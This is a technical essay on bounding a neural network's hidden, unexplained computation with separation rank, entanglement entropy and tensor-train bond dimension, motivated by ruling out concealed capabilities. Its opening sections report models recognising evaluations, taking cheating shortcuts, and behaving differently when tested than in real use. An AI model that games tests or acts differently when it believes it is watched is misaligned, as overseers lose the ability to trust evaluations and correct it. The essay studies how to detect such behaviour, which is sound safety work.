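# Entanglement and Bond Dimension as Bounds on a Neural Network's Hidden Computation

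## Cuts, ranks and the unexplained part of a network

Physicists use entanglement entropy and bond dimension to describe how strongly the parts of a large system depend on one another. Entanglement entropy measures the dependence between two parts, and bond dimension measures the size of a compressed description that keeps that dependence. Physicists developed both for quantum matter, where the full state of even fifty two-state particles takes more numbers than an ordinary computer can hold. But the definitions use only linear algebra and apply to any function of several inputs. A neural network is one such function, which takes in a string of words or a grid of pixels and returns numbers, using a long calculation with parameters set by training.

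Interpretability researchers can usually explain only part of how a trained network computes its outputs. An explanation of how a model answers some class of questions may predict its output on every test an analyst has run, but the model may still compute something else on untested inputs. If the analyst could show that this unexplained computation is too small to hold a second skill, that would rule out a concealed capability without a search for the inputs that trigger it. Entanglement entropy and bond dimension are candidates for an exact measure of its size.

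Test results have become harder to interpret, which weakens the case for the obvious alternative of running more tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute examines models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

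Models can behave differently when they suspect a test, but the relationship isn't simple. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. peralice describes this result, from a couple of days' work, as very tentative. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in a direction that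 depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. Applying conclusions from tests to other situations therefore requires further argument. A bound derived from the network's weights would hold regardless of what situation the model believed it was in.

### From a function to a matrix

If a network has $n$ inputs, each with $d$ possible values, then listing one of its output numbers for every possible input gives a table with $d^n$ entries. For a language model, the inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output could be the score of one particular next token. *Who can compete with quantum computers?*, a set of lecture notes by Waintal, Huang and Groth (2026), defines a tensor in this way, as a function from several discrete indices to numbers. The table is well defined and one can prove things about it, even though it is too large to write out for a real language model. With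 a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt of ten tokens, it has $10^{50}$ entries.

A *cut* divides the inputs into two groups, A and B. The table can then be rearranged as a matrix with one row for each joint setting $a$ of the inputs in A and one column for each joint setting $b$ of the inputs in B. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $f(a,b)$. Levine, Yakira and colleagues (2017) call this step matricization in *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement*, which applies the technique to image-recognition networks. If A has $k$ inputs, the matrix has $d^k$ rows and $d^{n-k}$ columns.

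Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, which here takes the form

$$f(a,b)=\sum_{k=1}^{R}\lambda_k\,u_k(a)\,v_k(b),\qquad \lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_R>0 .$$

Each term is a function of A times a function of B. The functions $u_k$ have unit length and are orthogonal to one another, as are the $v_k$, so the size of each term is its singular value $\lambda_k$. The number of terms, $R$, is the rank of the matrix. It is also the smallest number of such products that can sum to $f$, which is called the *separation rank*, or the Schmidt rank in physics. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) uses separation rank to measure how strong an interaction a network can model between the two sides of a cut.

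A function of rank 1 is a product, $f(a,b)=g(a)\,h(b)$, so changing the inputs in A only rescales how the output depends on B. A sum $g(a)+h(b)$ can have rank 2, because it is $g(a)\cdot 1+1\cdot h(b)$, even though its two sides do not interact in the everyday sense. Small ranks are therefore best read only as "close to separable".

Rank gives every term the same weight, including a term a million times smaller than the rest. Entanglement entropy takes account of size. Square the singular values, divide by their total so that they sum to 1, and take the Shannon entropy of the result:

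$$p_k=\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},\qquad S=-\sum_{k=1}^{R}p_k\log_2 p_k .$$

The entropy $S$ is zero for a product function and at most $\log_2 R$, a value it reaches only when all $R$ singular values are equal. A high entropy therefore implies a high rank, but a low entropy doesn't imply a low rank, because many tiny terms can increase $R$ while barely changing $S$.

The singular values also determine how well a shorter sum can do. Keep the $\chi$ largest terms and drop the others. The result is the best approximation to the matrix among all matrices of rank $\chi$, and the squared error, added up over every entry, is

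$$\sum_{k>\chi}\lambda_k^2 .$$

Waintal and colleagues call the importance of this theorem hard to overstate, and nearly all practical work with these methods rests on it.

The network need not be a quantum system. In quantum mechanics the table holds amplitudes, whose squared sizes are probabilities and must sum to 1, so the division in the formula for $p_k$ has a physical meaning. For a network, the division is a convention that removes the overall scale, so that $f$ and $1000f$ have the same entropy. Waintal and colleagues present the toolkit as linear algebra on very large vectors and matrices, "regardless of any particular application". Levine and colleagues prove that a certain type of image network is equivalent in algebraic form to a quantum wave function. Both are large tables of coefficients attached to products of simple functions.

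### The equality function

The smallest useful example compares two strings of two bits. Let $f(a,b)$ be 1 if $a=b$ and 0 otherwise, and let the cut put one string on each side. With rows and columns in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the identity matrix. Its four singular values all equal 1, so the separation rank is 4. Each $p_k$ is $1/4$, and the entropy is $-4\cdot\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14=2$ bits. The function is a sum of four products, one for each two-bit string. The product for 00, for example, equals 1 when both strings are 00 and 0 otherwise. Because the rank is 4, no sum of three products equals the function.

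For strings of $n$ bits, the matrix is the identity with $2^n$ rows. Its rank is $2^n$ and its entropy is $n$ bits, the largest values that a matrix of this size allows. At $n=20$, the sum needs 1,048,576 terms, yet the check is trivial because it only compares the strings bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch. The rank is high because every bit of $a$ affects how the output depends on $b$, and no row of the matrix is a combination of other rows. The rank reflects how much information has to pass across the cut, which has little to do with how hard the computation is.

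If $f$ is instead 1 only when both strings are 00, its matrix has a single 1, in the corner. This $f$ is the product of a function that tests whether $a$ is 00 and one that tests whether $b$ is 00, so the rank is 1 and the entropy is 0.

Entropy also depends on how the output is encoded. Suppose the equality function returns $-1$ instead of 0 for a mismatch. The output carries the same information. For two-bit strings the singular values become 2, 2, 2 and 2, and neither rank nor entropy changes. For ten-bit strings one singular value is 1022 and the other 1023 are all 2. The rank stays at 1024, but the entropy falls from 10 bits to about 0.08. This happens because almost every pair of long strings is a mismatch, so the new function is close to the constant $-1$, and a constant is a product, which has zero entropy. A network's entropy therefore means little without knowing how the researchers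 encoded the output and weighted the inputs. The definition above counts every possible input equally, including the vast majority that no user will ever type.

### Tensor trains and bond dimension

A single cut gives a single matrix. To describe the dependence among all the inputs at once, physicists write the large table as a *tensor network*, a set of small tables joined by summed indices. The simplest kind is a chain, with one small table for each input:

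$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}}T^{1}_{\alpha_1}(x_1)\,T^{2}_{\alpha_1\alpha_2}(x_2)\cdots T^{n}_{\alpha_{n-1}}(x_n).$$

Mathematicians call this a *tensor train* and physicists call it a *matrix product state*. The physicists' name describes how to evaluate it. Each input value $x_j$ selects one matrix from the $j$th table, and the output is the product of the selected matrices, with a row vector at one end and a column vector at the other. The *bond dimension* at a link is the number of values that its summed index $\alpha_j$ can take. The bond dimension of the whole train is the largest of these.

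A train with bond dimension $\chi$ holds about $nd\chi^2$ numbers, according to the review *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues, 2026). A function of 40 bits has a table of about 1.1 trillion entries, but if a train with bond dimension 16 can represent it, about 20,000 numbers are enough.

Every table has an exact tensor train. The standard construction reshapes the table into a matrix, with $x_1$ labelling the rows and all the other inputs together labelling the columns, and factorises it. The left factor is the first small table. The construction then reshapes the right factor so that the new index $\alpha_1$ and $x_2$ together label the rows, factorises again, and continues to the end of the chain. The ranks can grow by a factor of $d$ at each step until the middle, where they may reach $d^{n/2}$, and the tensor train is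 then no smaller than the table. It is smaller when the ranks turn out to be small, or when one discards small singular values along the way and accepts the error.

For a given ordering of the inputs, the separation ranks across the $n-1$ cuts of the chain are the smallest bond dimensions that any tensor train can have. Multiplying together all the tables to the left of link $j$, and doing the same on its right, gives a sum of $\chi_j$ terms, each a function of the left inputs times a function of the right inputs. The separation rank across that cut is the least possible number of such terms, so $\chi_j$ cannot be smaller. The step-by-step construction reaches this minimum at every link.

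The qualifier "for a given ordering" matters because the order of the inputs can greatly change the bond dimension a function needs. If the inputs of the equality function are ordered $a_1,a_2,b_1,b_2$, the middle link needs a bond dimension of 4. If they are interleaved as $a_1,b_1,a_2,b_2$, the links need bond dimensions of 2, 1 and 2. In the interleaved chain, the table for $a_1$ is the row vector $(1,0)$ when the bit is 0 and $(0,1)$ when it is 1, and the table for $b_1$ holds the same two vectors as columns. Their product is 1 if the bits match and 0 if they do not. The second pair works the same way, and multiplying the two results gives the equality function. For 20-bit strings, the first ordering needs a bond dimension of over a million, while the interleaved one still needs 2. Researchers who work with images or branching structures often arrange the tables in grids or trees instead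 of a chain. This changes which cuts small bond dimensions can handle, but some cuts need large ones in every arrangement.

### Area laws and volume laws

Physicists are often less interested in the entropy at one cut than in how it grows as the region A gets larger. Write $|A|$ for the number of inputs in a region and $|\partial A|$ for the size of its boundary, the number of neighbouring pairs with one member inside and one outside. An *area law* and a *volume law* are the two standard patterns:

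$$S(A)\le c\,|\partial A|\quad\text{(area law)},\qquad S(A)\approx c\,|A|\quad\text{(volume law)},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The names come from three-dimensional matter, in which the boundary of a region is a surface. On a square grid, a block with sides of length $L$ has a boundary proportional to $L$ and a size of $L^2$. On a chain, a run of neighbouring inputs has at most two ends however long it is, so an area law means that the entropy stays below a fixed ceiling.

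Tensor trains suit that case. The entropy across a single link of bond dimension $\chi$ is at most $\log_2\chi$. A run of inputs in the middle of the chain touches two links, so its entropy is at most $2\log_2\chi$, however long it is. Under a volume law, tensor trains become impractical as the number of inputs grows. If the first $L$ inputs have an entropy of $cL$, the bond dimension must be at least $2^{cL}$, which doubles each time $L$ grows by $1/c$.

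The equality function shows both patterns. If all of $a$ comes before all of $b$, the first $L$ inputs have an entropy of $L$ bits, up to the middle of the chain. If the bits are interleaved, no cut between neighbours has an entropy of more than 1 bit. Whether a function "obeys an area law" therefore depends on which inputs count as neighbours. Text has a natural order and pixels have a natural grid, but the internal values of a network usually have neither. Strictly, the laws also describe families of functions with ever more inputs, whereas one trained network has only a finite list of entropies, which more than one curve can fit.

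### Four ranks that are easy to confuse

Research on neural networks uses "rank" and "bond dimension" for several different objects, and a limit on one need not limit another.

The separation rank of the whole function depends only on the function, the cut and the encoding of the output. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same separation rank at every cut, even if their weights differ.

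A tensor train's bond dimension is a property of that particular description of a function, and it can be far larger than the function requires. One can add two functions by placing their trains side by side, which adds their bond dimensions. Subtracting a function from itself this way gives a train that represents zero but has twice the original bond dimension. The small tables are not unique either. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse at any link, and absorbing each into the neighbouring table, can change every number in both tables without changing the function. Because a stored model's bond dimension may be larger than necessary, it is best to compress the train before interpreting it.

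The rank of a reshaped weight matrix is further away still. Valverde and colleagues distinguish models that are tensor networks from ordinary networks whose weight matrices someone has rewritten as tensor networks, usually to save memory. In the latter case one takes the weight matrix of a layer, splits its row and column indices into several smaller indices, and factorises. The ranks that come out describe regularities among the stored parameters. They need not resemble the ranks of the function, as a small network for the equality function makes clear. Read the two $n$-bit strings as whole numbers and let $t=a-b$, which is a weighted sum of the input bits. Feed $t+1$, $t$ and $t-1$ to three hidden units, each of which replaces negative values by zero (the common ReLU activation). Then combine them:

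$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1).$$

This equals 1 when $t=0$ and 0 at every other whole number, so the network tests equality. Its three hidden units have identical input weights and differ only in the constant they add. The hidden weight matrix therefore has rank 1, although the function has separation rank $2^n$. Conversely, a network that multiplies its input by a large, irregular invertible matrix and then by the inverse has high-rank weights throughout but returns its input unchanged.

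The rank that matters most for concealed computation is the rank of the *residual*. Call the portion of the function that a decomposition reproduces and explains the *analysed part*, $g$. The residual is what remains, $r=f-g$. Across any cut the three ranks satisfy

$$|R(f)-R(g)|\;\le\;R(r)\;\le\;R(f)+R(g).$$

If the network and the explanation both have rank 4, this inequality allows the residual to have any rank from 0 to 8.

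In the two-bit equality example, suppose the analyst has noticed only that the network compares first bits. The analysed part $g$ is 1 when the first bits match. It has rank 2 and gives the right output on 12 of the 16 possible inputs. The residual is $-1$ on the four inputs where the first bits match and the second bits differ, and 0 on the rest. Those four entries lie in four different rows and four different columns, so the residual has rank 4 and an entropy of 2 bits, the same as the equality function. If the analyst had instead found only the case where both strings are 00, $g$ would be right on 13 inputs and the residual would have rank 3. An explanation can therefore give the right output on most inputs without reducing the rank of the part left unexplained.

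### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The rank of a function across a cut is a lower bound on the bond dimension at that link for any tensor train with the inputs in that order. Part of the table is enough to establish a bound. For example, one can run the network on every combination of 1,000 settings of A and 1,000 settings of B, and compute the rank of the resulting block. A block of a matrix cannot have a higher rank than the matrix itself, so if the block has rank 300, every such tensor train needs a bond dimension of at least 300 there. The bound does not apply to other ways of computing the function, which can be much smaller, as in the example above with three hidden units.

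Ruling out a concealed capability requires an upper bound on the rank of the residual, and sampling cannot give one. If the explanation matches the network on every combination in the sampled block, that block of the residual is all zeros and has rank 0. This shows only that the full residual has rank at least 0, because the entries outside the block could be anything. Behavioural tests have the same limitation, and arranging the test results as a matrix does not remove it. An upper bound has to come from structure, either through an explicit tensor train for the residual, which the analyst derives from the weights, or through a theorem that networks of a given design cannot exceed a certain rank.

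Even a proved upper bound on the rank restricts only how the two sides of the cut combine. A residual of rank 1 can still be a trigger, a change in behaviour on one rare input. Entropy also ignores scale. Rounding errors look much like random noise, and a matrix of random noise has close to the maximum entropy, so a harmless residual made up of tiny rounding errors can have very high entropy.

The analyst also needs a bound on the residual's size to limit how far the output can differ from the explanation. The squared singular values of $r$ sum to the total of $r^2$ over all inputs. If that total is at most $E$, no single output can differ from the explanation by more than $\sqrt{E}$. A bound on the average is much weaker. If the mean squared residual over all settings of 40 bits is one billionth, the fit would look excellent in most experiments. But the total is then about 1,100, so the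 network's output could still be off by 33 on one input.

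## Proofs of what a small bond dimension guarantees

If a network and its explanation are both tensor trains of small bond dimension, an analyst can compute the exact sum of the squared residual over all possible inputs without evaluating each input separately, and can decide whether the residual is zero everywhere. Today's language models are not tensor trains, so the results below describe the most favourable case.

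### One pass over the inputs

The output of a tensor train is a product of matrices, one for each input, and one can multiply them from left to right. Start with the row vector $v_1=T^1(x_1)$. For each later input, multiply by the matrix that the input selects:

$$v_j=v_{j-1}\,T^j(x_j).$$

The last vector, $v_n$, has a single entry, the output. The calculation carries at most $\chi$ numbers from one step to the next. Each update takes about $\chi^2$ multiplications, so the whole pass takes on the order of $n\chi^2$. With 40 inputs and a bond dimension of 16, that is about 10,000 multiplications. The calculation reads each input only once, so the first $j$ inputs can affect the output only through $v_j$.

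Computer scientists call this procedure a weighted automaton. An ordinary finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states. A weighted automaton with $\chi$ states keeps a number for every state, and each symbol selects a matrix that updates all the numbers together. The textbook version uses the same matrices at every position, while a tensor train may use different ones at each position.

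Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020) describe this correspondence in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* and extend it to recurrent neural networks, which read their input in order and update a list of hidden values. They prove that weighted automata are equivalent to recurrent networks of the same size whose update only multiplies hidden values by input values and adds up the products. This is a narrow class, because most recurrent networks also pass the result through a nonlinear function. They note that recurrent networks in general can represent any computable function.

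Parity is a simple example. The function is 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Two states are enough, "even so far" and "odd so far". The state starts at $(1,0)$, and the two matrices are

$$T(0)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 swaps its entries. The string 1011 takes the state through $(0,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the output is the second entry, 1. The bond dimension is 2 for any number of bits, even though flipping any single bit flips the output. So a function can depend heavily on all its inputs and still have a small bond dimension.

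The least possible bond dimension at a cut is the separation rank. Fixing the inputs in A leaves a function of the inputs in B, which is one row of the matrix for the cut. If the rank is $R$, the automaton's state only has to hold the $R$ coefficients that express this row as a linear combination of $R$ fixed rows. For parity, the only two distinct rows are the parity of the remaining bits and its opposite.

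Nisan proved in 1991 that the same minimum holds for algebraic branching programs, as *On the Hardness of Order Finding and Equivalence Testing for ROABPs* (Ramya and Shastri, 2025) explains. The programs here are layered diagrams in which each layer reads one input and no input is read twice. Each edge carries a polynomial in its layer's input, and the program's value is the sum, over all paths from start to finish, of the product of the polynomials along the path. This is the tensor-train formula in another notation, with the vertices of a layer standing for the values of a summed index. Nisan showed that the least number of vertices in each layer is the rank of a matrix of coefficients. When each input takes $d$ values, the conversion between a table's values and its polynomial coefficients is invertible, so this rank equals the separation rank.

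### What the logarithm of the bond dimension limits

In the parity automaton, one entry of the state is always 1 and the other is 0, so the state stores exactly $\log_2 2=1$ bit about the inputs so far. In general, $\log_2\chi$ limits the entanglement entropy across a cut, but a tensor train can carry more than $\log_2\chi$ bits across it, because the entries of the state are real numbers and a single real number can hold many bits.

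Take an automaton with two states that holds $(1,t)$ and replaces $t$ by $2t+x$ whenever it reads a bit $x$. The matrix for this update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

After 40 bits, $t$ is the whole number whose binary digits are those bits. It can take about 1.1 trillion values, so the state has recorded the entire input even though $\log_2\chi$ is still 1. If each entry is stored in $b$ bits, the correct limit on the memory is $\chi b$ bits.

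The small bond dimension does restrict how the output can depend on the stored number $t$. For any setting $b$ of the remaining inputs, the output is $\alpha(b)+\beta(b)\,t$, a straight line in $t$. So the automaton cannot, for instance, output 1 at one chosen value of $t$ and 0 at all others.

A simple step after the tensor train can remove even this restriction. Suppose the second half of the input spells another number, $u$, and the train computes

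$$-(t-u)^2=-t^2+2tu-u^2 .$$

This expression has three terms, so its rank at the middle cut is 3, and a state that holds a running total and its square keeps the bond dimension at 3 everywhere. The value is 0 if the two strings match and at most $-1$ if they do not. A rule that reports a match whenever the value exceeds $-\tfrac12$ therefore computes the equality function, which has rank $2^n$ for strings of $n$ bits. Language models usually end with a step of this kind, commonly by picking the token with the highest score. A proof that the scores have a small bond dimension would not show that the choices made from them also have one.

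### Discarding small singular values

Few functions have an exactly small rank at every cut. More often a few terms dominate, and one would like to drop the others and know the cost. The standard result dates from 2006. Verstraete and Cirac, in *Matrix product states represent ground states faithfully*, proved that for any function $f$ there is a tensor train $\hat f$ of bond dimension $\chi$ with

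$$\sum_x\bigl(f(x)-\hat f(x)\bigr)^2\;\le\;2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\;\sum_{k>\chi}\lambda_{j,k}^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_{j,k}$ is the $k$th singular value at link $j$.

Their proof scales $f$ so that its squares sum to 1 and writes it as an exact tensor train, with the values of each summed index ordered by singular value, largest first. Keeping only the first $\chi$ values of every index gives $\hat f$. Truncating one index loses the sum of its discarded squared singular values, and the rest of the train cannot increase this loss. The overlap between $f$ and $\hat f$, which is the sum of $f(x)\hat f(x)$ over all inputs, is therefore at least 1 minus the total loss over all indices. The squared distance between $f$ and $\hat f$ is at most 2 minus twice the overlap, so it is at most 2 times the total loss.

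The left side of the inequality is a squared error. Schuch, Wolf and colleagues (2007), in *Entropy scaling and simulability by Matrix Product States*, quote the bound without the square, which cannot be right in general. If a function has a single cut and the discarded squared weight is 0.0001 of the total, the best possible approximation has a squared error of 0.0001 and hence an error of 0.01. The unsquared bound would limit the error to 0.0002.

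A train of bond dimension $\chi$ has rank at most $\chi$ at every cut, so its squared error is at least the weight discarded at the worst cut. Together with the theorem, this puts the best achievable squared error between that weight and $2(n-1)$ times it. Finding the best train of a given bond dimension is NP-hard, according to Li and colleagues, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Truncating one link after another comes close to the best train, and Valverde and colleagues add that repeated sweeps back and forth along the chain can improve the result.

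To use the theorem on a network, an analyst needs the singular values at every cut. Computing them from the full table is infeasible for a long input, but computing them from an exact train with a bond dimension of, say, 500 is manageable. In practice, the theorem shows how far one can compress an existing train.

The bound also limits only the total error, not the error on each input. Suppose a function has 40 input bits and outputs of 1 or $-1$, and each of the 39 cuts discards one millionth of the squared weight. The theorem then limits the squared error to 0.0078% of the total squared weight, which is about 1.1 trillion. The compressed train could still have the wrong sign on about 21 million inputs.

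Dowling (2026), in *Classical Simulability from Operator Entanglement Scaling*, found the same gap between average and worst case in quantum physics. An operator in quantum physics represents a measurable quantity, and one can calculate its entanglement by treating its table as a long vector. Dowling proves that if this operator entanglement grows in proportion to the size of the system, no tensor train of manageable bond dimension reproduces the operator's expected value in every state. If it grows only logarithmically, as measured by a variant of entropy that gives more weight to small terms, a train of manageable bond dimension does reproduce the expected values on average over broad collections of states.

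The guarantee on averages does not extend to every state. Dowling constructs an operator with values of 1 and $-1$ whose truncation has a root-mean-square error that shrinks as the system grows, while the error in the worst state remains 2. Such a gap may be unusual in practice. In simulations of two standard models of particle chains with 12 sites, Dowling found that the worst-case error was not much larger than the average one, and a theorem about operators with random components suggests the same. But those chains follow fixed physical laws, whereas a network trained to behave well on typical inputs and badly on a few would be closer to the constructed example.

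### Exact tests of the residual

Let the network $f$ be a tensor train of bond dimension $\chi_1$, and let the analysed part $g$ be a tensor train of bond dimension $\chi_2$. Placing the two trains side by side gives a tensor train for the residual $r=f-g$ with bond dimension at most $\chi_1+\chi_2$, an explicit upper bound of a kind that sampling cannot provide.

The residual's total squared size follows from one more pass along the chain. In place of a state vector for one input string, carry a matrix $E_j$ that sums $v_j^{\mathsf T}v_j$ over every possible setting of the first $j$ inputs. Starting from $E_0=1$, the update is

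$$E_j=\sum_{x_j}T^j(x_j)^{\mathsf T}\,E_{j-1}\,T^j(x_j),\qquad E_n=\sum_x r(x)^2 .$$

*Matrix Product State Representations* (Perez-Garcia, Verstraete and colleagues) gives the general form of this calculation, which physicists use to normalise quantum states. It takes on the order of $nd\chi^3$ multiplications. If the network and the explanation both have bond dimension 16 and there are 40 input bits, the residual has bond dimension at most 32, and the sum over all 1.1 trillion inputs takes about five million multiplications.

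The sum can also weight inputs by their probability. If a second tensor train, of bond dimension $m$, gives the probability of each input, the same pass computes the average squared residual under those probabilities, and the amount of computation grows with $m$. Weighted automata include hidden Markov models, a simple family of statistical models for sequences, so an analyst could average over text generated by such a model. Real text is more complicated, so the result would be relevant to it only to the extent that the model resembles real text.

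If $E_n$ is zero, the residual is zero on every input, and the explanation is complete. Rounding can make this test unreliable, because double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits. With 64 input bits and outputs near 1, the squared outputs of the network sum to about $1.8\times10^{19}$, as do those of the explanation. Subtracting these sums can leave a rounding error in the thousands, enough to hide a completely wrong answer on one input. Exact fractions avoid this problem, though the numbers get longer.

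Another test uses only linear algebra and also finds a counterexample if there is one. It reads the inputs in order and keeps a list of partial inputs whose state vectors are linearly independent. The list never has more than $\chi$ members, because the vectors have $\chi$ entries. At each step, the test extends every partial input on the list by each possible next value and drops any whose state vector is a linear combination of those already kept. Because the updates are linear, the kept vectors still span every state that the automaton can reach. If every complete input produced by the last extension gives 0, the residual is zero everywhere. Otherwise, any that gives a nonzero value is an input on which the network and the explanation disagree. This test also takes on the order of $nd\chi^3$ operations.

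The test decides whether two weighted automata are equivalent, since they are equivalent exactly when their difference is zero. In algebra, the same task is an example of polynomial identity testing, which means deciding whether a formula equals zero everywhere. In *Quasipolynomial-time Identity Testing of Non-Commutative and Read-Once Oblivious Algebraic Branching Programs*, Forbes and Shpilka (2012) credit Raz and Shpilka with an efficient test for branching programs whose weights are visible.

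### Testing without the weights

Forbes and Shpilka's own question was what one can do with queries alone, when the weights are hidden. They construct a fixed list of query points such that any nonzero train within given limits on its size is nonzero at one of them or more. The order of the inputs has to be known. For $n$ inputs with $d$ values each and bond dimension $\chi$, the list has at most

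$$\mathrm{poly}(n,d,\chi)^{O(\log n)}$$

points, which is more than any polynomial in $n$ but far fewer than $d^n$. Gurjar, Korwar and Saxena (2016), in *Identity Testing for Constant-Width, and Any-Order, Read-Once Oblivious Arithmetic Branching Programs*, reduced the number to $n^{O(\log\chi)}$ when calculating with ordinary numbers. For a fixed bond dimension, that is polynomial in the number of inputs.

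Random queries work even better. By the Schwartz–Zippel theorem, a nonzero polynomial of total degree $D$ is zero with probability at most $D/s$ at a point chosen by drawing each input at random from a set of $s$ values. A residual on 40 bits is a polynomial of degree at most 40, so with each input drawn from 4,000 values, a single query misses a nonzero residual with probability at most 1%, and three independent queries all miss it with probability at most one in a million.

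These queries, however, put numbers such as 2,731 where the function expects a bit. A tensor train can accept such numbers if we extend each small table linearly beyond 0 and 1: $T(z)=(1-z)\,T(0)+z\,T(1)$. A residual that is 1 only when all 40 bits are 1 then becomes the product $z_1z_2\cdots z_{40}$, which is nonzero at almost every point. But an ordinary language model accepts only tokens, and even if an analyst feeds other numbers into its first layer, its output need not follow the polynomial that agrees with it on tokens. If queries are restricted to the original inputs, the shortcut no longer works, because a residual of bond dimension 1 can be nonzero on a single input, and only a query at that input detects it.

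If the function can be queried at other points, those queries can recover the whole train. Klivans and Shpilka showed how to reconstruct a branching program efficiently from its values at chosen points, given a counterexample to each wrong guess. The difference between a guess and the true function is also a small branching program, so random queries can supply the counterexamples. Forbes and Shpilka replace the random queries with their fixed list.

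### Finding the largest output

For safety, an analyst would most like to know the largest value that the residual takes on any input. Even for a tensor train of bond dimension 3, finding it can be NP-hard. One can see this from the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some of the whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ add up to a target $t$. Let the bit $x_i$ say whether to include $a_i$, and consider

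$$f(x)=-\Bigl(\sum_i a_ix_i-t\Bigr)^2 .$$

The state $(1,s,s^2)$, where $s$ is the running sum, is enough to compute this. Including a number $c$ multiplies the state by

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&c&c^2\\0&1&2c\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns it into $(1,\,s+c,\,(s+c)^2)$. The final column, with entries $-t^2$, $2t$ and $-1$, produces the output. The largest output is 0 exactly when some subset hits the target. For the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14, a target of 17 gives a maximum of 0, since $3+14=17$. A target of 16 gives $-1$, because no subset comes closer than 17.

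A fast method for finding the largest output of every tensor train of bond dimension 3 would therefore solve every subset-sum problem. Adding a large enough constant to $f$ makes all its outputs positive without raising the bond dimension above 3, so the largest absolute value is just as hard to find. The difficulty depends on the precision of the state. If the numbers $a_i$ are small, the running sum takes few distinct values, and an algorithm can keep track of them all. Subset-sum problems become hard when the numbers have many digits, and a state with three real entries can hold such numbers.

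An analyst can still use the square root of the total squared residual as an upper limit on the residual's largest value. On 40 bits, this limit can be too high by a factor of up to $2^{20}$, about a million, which happens when the residual has the same size everywhere. Multiplying the residual by itself, an operation in Waintal and colleagues' toolkit for tensor trains, gives a train for $r^2$. Its total squared size is the sum of $r^4$, and the fourth root of that sum overestimates the largest value by a factor of at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$. However, squaring a residual of bond dimension 32 can produce a train of bond dimension 1,024. Higher powers tighten the limit further, but the trains soon become too large to handle.

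### The order of the inputs

All these guarantees assume a good order for the inputs. For the equality function on 20-bit strings, the order made the difference between a bond dimension of 2 and one of over a million. Ramya and Shastri prove that, for a function given as an algebraic circuit, even approximating the smallest bond dimension that any order achieves to within a constant factor is NP-hard. Their proof starts with a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and builds a polynomial with one input for each point and one factor for each line. Every line that crosses a cut doubles the rank at that cut. Finding the best order is then the same as arranging the points in a row to minimize the largest number of lines crossing any cut, which was already known to be NP-hard. They also show that finding the best order remains NP-hard for quadratic functions, which contain only products of two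 inputs.

A small tensor train in any one order gives a valid upper bound, no matter how the analyst chose that order. If every order the analyst tries needs a huge bond dimension, a small train may still exist in another order.

### Networks with loops

Chains also have the advantage that cutting a single link splits them in two, so one pass can carry everything across. The same holds for trees. A single ring of tables is only slightly worse. Schuch and colleagues note in their work on entropy scaling that a ring of bond dimension $\chi$ fits into an ordinary train of bond dimension $\chi^2$, because a cut crosses the ring twice.

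In a square grid, the number of crossings grows with the size of the grid. *Entanglement and tensor network states* (2013) explains that, whatever order the tables are combined in, some intermediate table will have a number of indices proportional to the side of the grid. For a 50 by 50 grid with bond dimension 2, that table can have around $2^{50}$ entries, or about $10^{15}$.

A cleverer method is unlikely to avoid this in general. Schuch, Wolf and colleagues prove in *The computational complexity of PEPS* that summing over the indices of such a grid is #P-complete, even at bond dimension 2. #P is the class of problems that count how many inputs satisfy a yes-or-no condition, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any input does. In their proof, a grid encodes a calculation that evaluates the condition on all inputs together, so the grid's value gives the count. Computing a good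 approximation is also hard.

*Hand-waving and Interpretive Dance* (2016), an introductory course on tensor networks, uses graph colouring as a more direct example of how loops make a network hard to evaluate. Each point of the graph holds a table that is 1 if all its indices name the same colour and 0 otherwise. Each line holds a table that is 1 if the colours at its two ends differ and 0 otherwise. Summing over all the indices counts the ways to colour the graph from a fixed set of colours so that no two neighbours match. For a chain of $n$ points and three colours, the bond dimension is 3 and the answer is $3\cdot2^{n-1}$, since each new point only has to avoid the colour before it. In a graph with many loops, the bond dimension is still 3, but a choice made early on can conflict with one made much later, and the counting problem is #P-complete.

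*Nonstabilizerness of quantum tensor network states is intractable in two dimensions* (2026) cites a proof that the sum is hard to calculate to within a small fraction of its true value even for typical grids, not just specially constructed ones. Physicists still routinely use approximate methods on grids, and these work well for many natural materials. Such methods can estimate the size of a residual, but they can't prove that it is small because their error has no guaranteed bound.

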